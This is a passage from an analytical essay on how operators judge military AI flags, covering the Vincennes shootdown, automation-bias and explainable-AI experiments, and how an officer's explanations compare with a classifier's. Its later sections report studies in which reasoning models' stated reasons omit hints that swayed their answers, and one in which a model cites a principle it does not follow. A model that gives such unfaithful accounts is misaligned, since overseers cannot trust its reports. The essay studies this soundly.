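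The crew had no correct identification of the airliner to reject. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to make that judgment. Aegis also did not flag an attack by itself, since no track set off its automatic alerts during the engagement. The airliner's first designation was "unidentified assumed hostile", and regional orders required ships to treat every track that originated in Iran as an assumed enemy. The crew did have correct measurements, but some members misread or did not consult them, and the crew believed a stray reading from another device. Believing that reading is closer to following a wrong flag than to rejecting a correct one.

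The reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crowe thought the false report of a descent probably did not decide the outcome, because an attacker could also climb, use a civil transponder code or fly in an air corridor. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems stronger, because Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and had waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was still looking for evidence when he heard that the aircraft was diving at the ship.

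Some of Rogers's evidence of an attack also did not depend on the crew's mistakes. The aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was flying towards the ship, and answered none of the warnings. But its silence was weak evidence. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not normally monitor. Three others addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft by its course and speed. Only the last, from the nearby frigate USS Sides, included the airliner's transponder code, and it came less than a minute before Rogers decided to fire.

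Some people did interpret the contact correctly. An officer on the Vincennes told Rogers it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. On the Sides, one officer judged it was no threat, and another crew member remembered people shouting that it was a commercial aircraft.

Blame fell on the crew rather than the machine even before the report came out. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. That fairly describes the altitude error, but Crowe also wanted designers to improve the displays, for instance by showing on the large screens whether a contact was climbing or descending. The earlier advice to look beyond the screen depends on someone having read it correctly. On the Vincennes, a glance at the altitude display would have been the quickest useful check.

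### Which error is more common

No study gives a general ratio between the two errors, and the measured rates vary widely. Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of wrong prompts in the flight simulator, while the West Point cadets followed about 8 per cent and the civilians about 18 per cent. Military training cannot explain most of this difference, because the civilians also did far better than Skitka's students. The tasks also differed, as Skitka's students were busy with a joystick when the prompt arrived, while Kahn's cadets and civilians had studied the aircraft and chosen an answer before they received any advice.

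Operators probably follow wrong flags more often when the flag arrives before they have formed a view, when they are busy, and when the machine has long been reliable. They are more likely to reject correct flags when they have already reached a different answer, have seen the machine fail, or can picture the civilians a strike would kill. An air-defence crew that notices a track only because its symbol turns red is therefore more at risk of following a wrong flag. A targeting officer who studies a building and its neighbours for an hour is more at risk of rejecting a correct one, unless commanders are pressing for more strikes.

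Surveys leave out much of what would lead an operator to follow or override a flag. They usually last minutes, so they cannot show the effects of months of correct flags, which encourage inattention, or months of false ones, which encourage disbelief. They also don't reproduce the fatigue of a long watch. Tired operators may do whatever takes the least effort, which could mean following the flag in one unit and silencing the alarm in another.

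The experiment in *Black Box Warfare* also lacked command pressure, which may explain why it found aversion in the same military whose officers reportedly approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds each. Participants had no commander demanding more targets and no long list of names to clear. Someone who hesitates over an AI recommendation in a survey might approve it quickly when ordered to accept it.

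Past disasters can also create pressure. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the US military told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The Vincennes shot down the airliner 14 months after the Stark attack.

Experiments can also measure whether AI improves decisions, which is more useful than knowing how often people agree with it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did this for the Australian Army in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. They studied how moral decisions in battle would be affected by software that quickly draws a soldier's attention to weapons, camouflage or vehicles in a camera feed. They used a choice experiment, which infers what sways people from the options they pick, followed by open-ended questions. Their earlier pilot study had led to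 a call for tighter controls on other influences, and the comparison between cadets in 2025 and civilians in 2022 also has too little control over them.

Accident records cannot settle the matter either, because following a wrong flag can leave wreckage, victims and an official inquiry, while rejecting a correct one may leave no trace if the missile misses or the target drives away. Pearl Harbor is a famous exception. On the morning of the attack in 1941, two radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft, and an officer told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers from the same direction. The radar had not labelled the aircraft hostile, but the officer made a similar mistake when he relied on outside information that made a harmless explanation plausible and did not check it.

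Even if operators reject too many correct flags, they may still approve many wrong ones, because the system produces so many flags. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the analysts' targets and half of the system's, and that 10 per cent of the approved targets are wrong in both cases. They would approve 9 wrong targets a year from the analysts and more than 900 from the system.

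## Whether the machine's reasons help the operator decide

A flag alone gives operators little to judge it by, so designers often add an explanation of why the system raised it. Research on such explanations is called explainable AI. Few papers in the field test whether the explanations help people, according to the survey *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

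### What a system can show beside a flag

Suppose a drone films a truck carrying irrigation pipes, parked on a farm track, and software flags it as a mobile rocket launcher. The system might show the operator any of six things that could help them notice the mistake.

An operator can read a confidence score, such as 94 per cent, in about a second. The software computes the score from the classifier's output and, ideally, calibrates it. If the score is 81 and the threshold is 80, the operator can see that the truck barely qualified. But a classifier trained without any pictures of irrigation pipes might well give this truck a 94, which would make the mistaken flag look more reliable.

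A heat map highlights the parts of the image that raised the classifier's score. One method covers small patches of the image in turn and records how far the score drops each time. The operator needs a few seconds to see which parts are highlighted. If the trees are highlighted, the classifier may be responding to the surroundings, like a well-known test classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. If the pipes are highlighted, the operator learns very little, because launch tubes would be highlighted too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's answers with an uninformative heat map than with no explanation.

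If the flag combines several kinds of data, the system can list the most influential inputs, which software finds by varying the inputs and measuring how the score changes. For the truck, the list might be "2 km from a launch site, long cylindrical load, parked under trees", which takes perhaps five seconds to read. An operator who knows that the enemy abandoned the launch site last year would discount a flag that depends mainly on location.

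Software finds similar past cases by comparing the classifier's internal numbers for this truck with those for its training images, then displays the closest matches. Comparing four small pictures with the truck might take the operator 10 to 20 seconds. The operator has reason to doubt the flag if every match is a launcher filmed in a desert, or if the tubes are mounted differently. Matches are less useful if nobody confirmed their labels on the ground.

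The system can also show the operator the source reports behind the flag, such as the full video, an intercepted call or a database entry, with their dates. The software only has to keep a record of what it used, but reviewing the sources takes from half a minute to many minutes. Earlier footage might show a farmer loading the pipes. The dates might show that the database entry is ten years old, or that two reports came from the same satellite pass.

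A language model can also write a rationale from the data and the flag. Reading 100 words takes about 25 seconds at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. The operator may be able to check a claim in the text against the picture and find, for example, that a load described as "tubes on a raised mount" is lying flat. Even if the claims match the picture, the text may not describe what actually produced the flag.

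### Agreeing more and judging better

Designers hope that explanations will lead operators to rely on the AI appropriately. To do that, an explanation has to help operators tell correct flags from incorrect ones. An explanation that only makes them more willing to agree can easily be mistaken for a success.

Suppose that operators who see no reasons follow 90 per cent of right flags and 60 per cent of wrong ones. A persuasive display makes them follow more of both. An informative display makes them follow fewer wrong flags and just as many right ones. If a wrongful engagement counts as three misses, the losses per 1,000 flags are:

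| Display | Right flags followed | Wrong flags followed | Loss if 8% of flags are wrong | Loss if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 90% | 60% | 236 | 950 |
| Persuasive | 95% | 73% | 221 | 1,120 |
| Informative | 90% | 40% | 188 | 650 |

In the raid, where 8 per cent of flags are wrong, the persuasive display reduces the loss even though it doesn't help operators tell correct flags from wrong ones. A commander could get the same result by ordering crews to obey the flags more often. If half the flags were wrong, the persuasive display would do harm, but the informative one would still help. A study can't distinguish the two displays if it records only how often people accept the advice. This limitation applies to the finding in *Black Box Warfare* that source data made officers less averse to the AI.

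### Reasons that people can check

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier studies had used an AI much more accurate than its users, so anything that made users agree with the AI more often improved the results. For their own study, they recruited 1,626 people online and chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

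On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and unaided people 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the highlights reached 88. Explanations brought no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. They generally raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, although on the book reviews the highlights helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

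Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which an explanation did help. In their first two experiments, 510 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The drawn route made no clear difference on mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, but on mazes 50 squares wide, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than showing the answer alone.

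The researchers attribute this to the effort of checking. Spotting where a line drawn through a large maze crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. Following written directions is nearly as much work as solving it, so people don't check them. The same theory predicts that people will check more when more depends on the answer. But in a later study, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide, yet tended to accept wrong AI advice more often.

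*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the method. This fits the mazes, where a person can see the mistake in a wrong route. It also explains why a heat map of the truck helps so little, since a patch of colour over some pipes doesn't show whether the answer is wrong.

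*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a conceptual paper that discusses military AI, argues that explanations help only people who already trust both the system and its explanations. That seems right for the heat map, because the operator cannot confirm that the coloured patch drove the score. It is less convincing for the video of a farmer loading pipes, because even an operator who distrusts the whole system can watch it.

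*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested a task closer to military work, in which people chose the best uninhabited vehicle for a job with help from an automated aid. They used the aid's advice more accurately when it displayed its reasoning, but not when it displayed its confidence. The reasoning may have helped because people could compare it with what the job required. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that letting operators choose how much to see gave no improvement over a fixed display, so designers may as well decide in advance what the screen shows.

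### Rationales written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent argument for nearly any answer. Kim and colleagues (2025) used this in their experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to a factual question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. They showed the answers to 308 people, with or without the explanation and with or without links to sources. The questions were hard enough that most people got them wrong on their own.

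| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, which is what an informative display should do. Adding the explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. People shown a wrong answer were also more confident in their final choice when the answer came with an explanation. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor test of a display. Rosbach and colleagues found something similar among pathology experts, who relied on the AI more when they felt more confident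 while using it.

However, the sources took time. When the answer was wrong, people who had only the links spent about 83 seconds per question, compared with 53 for those who saw the answer alone. Those with only the links opened one in just 28 per cent or so of cases, and several said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. A long list of reports on a targeting display could similarly reassure an officer who never opens one.

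Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One of the three put Brazil's share of South Americans at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million and about 430 million, which make the share about half. People did better when the explanation contained a contradiction. An operator who spots one in a rationale has a strong reason to doubt the flag, but finding none means little, since nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had none either.

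Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the wording of a model's rationale affects people's decisions. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. They saw a language model's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the predictions significantly more often with the neutral rationale than with none, and much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive rationales also slowed people down, even without counting the time the text took to appear.

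The experiment used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the extra agreement would do less harm on average, but people would be no better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach changes when the advice appears. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer.

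When the AI gave wrong advice about which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced agreement with it from 64 to 48 per cent and raised the share of correct choices from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forcing only partly offset the harm from the wrong advice. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

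Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the advice was right. If forcing had the same effects on decisions about threat flags, and a wrongful engagement were three times as bad as a miss, it would be worthwhile only if more than about 9 per cent of flags were wrong. In the raid, about 8 per cent are. A study of meals is not a sound basis for a Patriot crew's procedure, but the calculation shows that making people think first can do more harm than good when the machine is nearly always right.

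It also takes time, and in experiments by Swaroop and colleagues it did not make hurried people noticeably more accurate overall. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, summarises research in which people relied on AI more when they had little time to look at the case before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. A commander who can add only a few seconds therefore has to choose whether to add them before or after the advice.

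Trained professionals may form a first judgment without being made to. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 trauma clinicians had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Clinicians who saw a summary of the patient's data and then a recommendation had 1.8 times the odds of deciding correctly compared with those who had no AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions.

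The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already moved on. Among clinicians who had answered but were still looking, a right recommendation corrected 15 wrong answers and left 51 unchanged. A wrong recommendation changed 2 right answers to wrong ones and left 29 unchanged. These clinicians were hard to persuade, but they resisted bad advice more than good. The recommendation can't explain the whole improvement. Answers given before it appeared were right 64 per cent of the time in the group that would get a recommendation and 55 per cent in the other AI group, even though both groups had seen the same kind of summary.

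### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations so that a study of X-rays could be compared with one of hotel reviews. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

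Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. In one study they cite, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73, but together they reached only 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. An operator who can't tell a launcher from a pipe truck unaided will probably not learn to do so from the machine's reasons.

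In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update covering only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that AI agents had found and analysed. The overall pattern was the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner by 0.35. This time, studies with explanations did show larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call that analysis exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ in other ways. When the AI is the better partner, a display that merely persuaded people to follow it would also produce a larger gain over people working alone. Results on both measures were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In the truck's case, the software could find vehicles and the operator could check what this one had been doing that morning.

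### Five seconds, thirty seconds and ten minutes

None of these experiments compared displays for a threat flag under set time limits, so the choice of display has to rest on how long each one takes to read and on what the operator could check.

If the operator has five seconds, the screen should show the picture of the truck, the probability that it is a launcher given the current base rate, and at most one warning. The designers should choose in advance which warnings could change a decision, such as "location data ten years old" or "never tested in snow". The evidence on confidence scores is mixed, but a number takes a second to read and shows whether a flag barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it. A heat map would use up most of the five seconds, and the operator could not finish reading a paragraph.

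Thirty seconds is enough time to check one source if the software opens it for the operator. Finding the right report in a list of links could take all of that time. For the truck, the best source is probably a clip from earlier in the day or a view from another angle, shown with the date and origin of each input and the strongest evidence against the flag. A short list of influential inputs is also worth including if location or an old record accounts for most of the score.

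An officer with ten minutes can judge the footage before seeing the system's assessment. The officer may already know that software picked out the truck, but the system can hold back the label, score and reasons until the officer has written down what the vehicle appears to be. It can then show the full source reports, along with similar cases in which someone confirmed on the ground what the vehicle was. A written rationale is useful at this point as an index, if every claim in it links to the supporting frame or report. If the officer has written "pipes" and the rationale cites a raised launch mount, the officer can go straight to that frame.

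## How an officer's explanation compares with an algorithm's

An officer's stated reasons for judging a boat hostile are not always what led to the judgment, and people can sometimes get a comparable explanation from a threat classifier. Even so, a common complaint about classifiers is that they only produce a score, while an officer can explain the decision. According to Emma Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms more than to opaque judges, recruiters and doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

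### Confident reasons that did not cause the choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot say what influenced them. In one of their own experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

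In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named a detergent. The pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

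Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third credited his hint. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

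Nisbett and Wilson argue that people work out their reasons much as an onlooker would, by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. People's explanations are therefore accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An officer who says that a boat was heading straight for the ship may well be right about why they flagged it. The same officer is less likely to mention that the boat was last on a list of six, even if its position affected the choice.

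These experiments do not show how often ordinary explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be mistaken. Critics also faulted their statistics, and a reanalysis of one study found that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

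Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants noticed no more swaps with 5 seconds to choose than with 2, but somewhat more with unlimited time. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, such as by praising a woman's smile when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn.

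The Psychologist reports Johansson as saying that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. In a follow-up by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, people later often remembered the swapped-in picture as their own choice.

An investigator cannot tell from an officer's confidence or attention to detail whether a stated reason came before or after the decision. Identifying a target is quite different from choosing a face, because officers have training and written criteria, and a wrong answer matters to them. But the airline pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that had never appeared were also trained professionals.

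### What people mean by a machine's explanation

An engineer can trace a computation by recording the inputs and every calculation that led to the score. The trace is a true account of what the program did, but it may be impossible to read. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give the example of an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, one of whose decisive internal features is:

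x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Each x is the colour value of one pixel. The program calculated exactly this formula, but the formula may not correspond to anything people have a word for, such as a bow or a gun mount.

Software can instead approximate the computation with a simpler account. It might vary the inputs around one case and fit a short rule to the results, such as "high speed and a direct course raise the score". This rule could match the classifier on 90 of 100 similar boats and still be wrong about the boat in question. Günther and Kasirzadeh object that nobody can check whether the approximation captures a feature that nobody can interpret. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve users' working understanding of a system and help them justify decisions based on it. That seems right if someone has tested how well the approximation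 predicts the classifier's behaviour, because otherwise users can't know whether their understanding is correct.

A language model can also write out reasons in ordinary sentences, either for its own decision or for a separate classifier's output. A model given only the classifier's inputs and score has no record of the steps between them, so its explanation is a guess, though possibly a well-informed one.

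### How often written reasons leave out the cause

Researchers can test a model's written reasons by changing one thing in the question and seeing whether the answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's verdict on Jordan, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

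In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young (2026) ran a large test of this kind on 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions and added misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the working acknowledged the hint 39.7 per cent of the time for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. The kind of training predicted this rate better than model size did. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment, as three methods of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

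Most users see only the final answer, which leaves out more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the working and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

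Someone who read only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in about a third of cases. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention it in any of its 819 answers. These figures are rough because a word search misses paraphrases and can pick up unrelated uses of a word like "source". Some models may also have reached the same wrong answer without the hint.

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other models, acting as observers, then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers calculated

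gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 6 of every 20 mistakes, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. That is a reason to be wary of a rationale written for a classifier by a separate language model.

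However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions, which the stated principle cannot explain.

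Larger models may not solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to name an edit that would change their own answer, and found that the edit worked more often in larger models, with a 12-point rise for each doubling in size. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models. None of these experiments involved military targets, so the percentages don't measure a targeting system's error rate.

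### Should machines meet a higher standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is usually a double standard. A judge who explains a sentence lists the factors that mattered and perhaps how much each weighed. Nobody expects the judge to describe the brain activity that produced those weights, and the judge could not do so.

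Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance describes how the parts work together, and the intentional stance refers to beliefs and desires. "Mary stayed home on Saturday because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation, and a map of her neurons would only obscure it. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be at a similar level. For example, a driver could learn from an insurance program that driving less at night would have lowered the premium.

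They object to a 2018 recommendation by a House of Lords committee that regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in some fields even if it is less accurate. They think this could keep better tools out of the fields that need them most. But they accept that a stricter standard would probably be justified for machines that became far more accurate and fair than people. They also exclude lethal autonomous weapons from their argument that built-in bias is a smaller problem for machines than for people.

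Günther and Kasirzadeh use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, to defend the double standard. The crash killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. To help prevent another crash, an investigator needs to know that one faulty sensor could trigger this, which is an explanation from the design stance. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it would not help.

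People can inspect and change an algorithm's design much more easily than a brain's. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are also more responsible for the algorithm's design, and should by default demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. They accept that other considerations can override this default, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque tool. They also argue that some classifiers have no reasons that anyone could state in ordinary terms. If nobody can say what a classifier's pixel formula represents, there is no belief to attribute to the program, and only its design can be explained.

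The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both want decisions to be as transparent as possible when transparency has few drawbacks. Zerilli and colleagues are right that an officer's reasons don't show what happened in the officer's brain, but that is a poor reason to give up a trace of the classifier that could reveal a faulty sensor. They also hold that the standard should rise with the stakes, whoever makes the decision, and that high-stakes work calls for regular checks of performance as well as qualifications. By that principle, armed forces should score their officers' identifications as carefully as a classifier's.

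Another argument, from medicine, is that proven accuracy can matter more than any explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons had a persuasive theory for removing as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, but trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, regulators should approve a system for the tasks on which it has proved accurate, whether or not anyone can explain it. One reply is that results also depend on how doctors respond to a system, so a slightly less accurate one that they understand might help patients more.

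The argument that accuracy can take the place of an explanation is only as strong as the testing behind it. An air-defence classifier can be tested on thousands of recorded tracks whose identities are known. But if a system flags people as suspected militants and nobody reliably learns whether they were, its accuracy is unproven and cannot replace an explanation.

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect AI to recommend strategies too unusual for commanders to understand. They compare its explanations to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which satisfies a child but is untrue. They propose a check like the one used by artillery units, which fire only when independent calculations of the aim agree. Several separately developed AI systems would analyse the same problem, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This would catch errors made by only one system, but not errors that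 the systems share.

### An officer and a classifier flag the same boat

Suppose a small boat approaches a warship at dusk. An officer on the bridge flags it as an attacker, and so does a classifier that uses the ship's radar and cameras. The ship fires and kills two fishermen on their way home.

The officer tells an investigator that the boat was closing at 45 knots with something hidden under a tarpaulin. The classifier gave the boat a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.80. A separate language model added a sentence saying that the high speed and covered load suggested explosives.

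The investigator can cross-examine the officer with questions that nobody prepared for. The officer says they read the speed off the display and saw the tarpaulin before they called the boat hostile, but the bridge recording shows that the tarpaulin came into view four seconds after the call. It therefore cannot have prompted the call, although the officer may sincerely remember that it did. The language model can answer follow-up questions too, but its answers are new text based on the same data and add no evidence about how the classifier reached 0.91.

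The classifier can process the saved inputs again, but the officer cannot make the decision again without knowing that the men were fishermen. If the same version of the software returns 0.91, the investigator has a sound basis for further tests, and if it doesn't, something is missing from the record. A language model may be harder to rerun. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation may itself affect the answer. An investigator would need to run it many times and record how often each answer came up.

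Next, the investigator changes the classifier's inputs one at a time:

| Change to the saved inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| Tarpaulin removed from the picture | 0.90 |
| Course altered to pass behind the ship | 0.83 |
| Speed reduced from 45 to 22 knots | 0.46 |

Only the change in speed brings the score below the threshold. The radar log shows that the tracking software had briefly confused the boat, whose real speed was 22 knots, with a faster one. The written rationale was right that speed raised the score, but it also cited the tarpaulin, which hardly affected it. The officer had read the same false speed from the display, so the two flags were not independent evidence of an attack.

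Tests like these can mislead. If a direct course and a high speed were each enough to keep the score above 0.80, changing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. An edited picture may also be unlike anything the classifier would process at sea. Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by comparing real cases that differed in one or two features.

The nearest equivalent for the officer is to show the recording to other officers who don't know how it ended. Suppose 8 out of 10 call the boat hostile when the display reads 45 knots, and 3 out of another 10 do when it reads 22. This would suggest that the false speed sways officers with that training, but wouldn't prove that it swayed this one.

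Doctrine is easier to apply to the officer than to the classifier. If the rules allow fire only after a boat has ignored two warnings, the investigator can ask which warnings the officer gave and how the boat responded. The classifier may have no step that checks whether a boat ignored a warning. The investigator can still run it on recordings of 200 boats that obeyed warnings and count how many it flags. This tests whether its results fit the doctrine but doesn't show that it applies the rule.

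An officer may also lie to protect a career or a colleague, and the investigator can check the officer's account against recordings, other witnesses and earlier statements. A classifier that only produces scores gives no explanation that could be false, though someone could have altered its logs. With a reasoning model, the investigator should ask for the written reasoning as well as the answer, since Young found that many influences on the answer appeared only in the reasoning. He suspects that this gap comes from training rather than deliberate deception. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer gets an incomplete account.

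The officer's great advantage is that they share the investigator's concepts. If the officer says, "I took them for fishermen until they sped up", the investigator can guess fairly well how the officer would treat a ferry or a drifting raft. A classifier's label of "hostile boat" may stand for a pattern of speeds and pixels that fits attackers in its training data but fails on an unfamiliar kind of fishing boat. Language models use human words, and the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured show that those words carry information. But the car dilemma shows that a model can state a familiar principle and then fail to follow it.

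### Which explanation serves which purpose

When time is short, the most useful explanation points to something the operator can check. "It is doing 45 knots" is useful from either the officer or the machine, because someone can compare the figure with a second sensor or look at the boat's wake. The operator does not need to know whether speed really caused the flag, because if the speed is false, the case for firing is weaker either way. A full trace would take too long to read.

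To find the cause afterwards, an investigator should rely mainly on saved inputs, reruns and altered cases. These methods work better on the classifier than on the officer, provided that someone kept the data and the exact software version. The officer's account is still useful early on because it suggests what to test. In the boat case, the officer's mention of the display led investigators to the false speed. What the officer said aloud before firing is better evidence than what they remember after learning who was on board.

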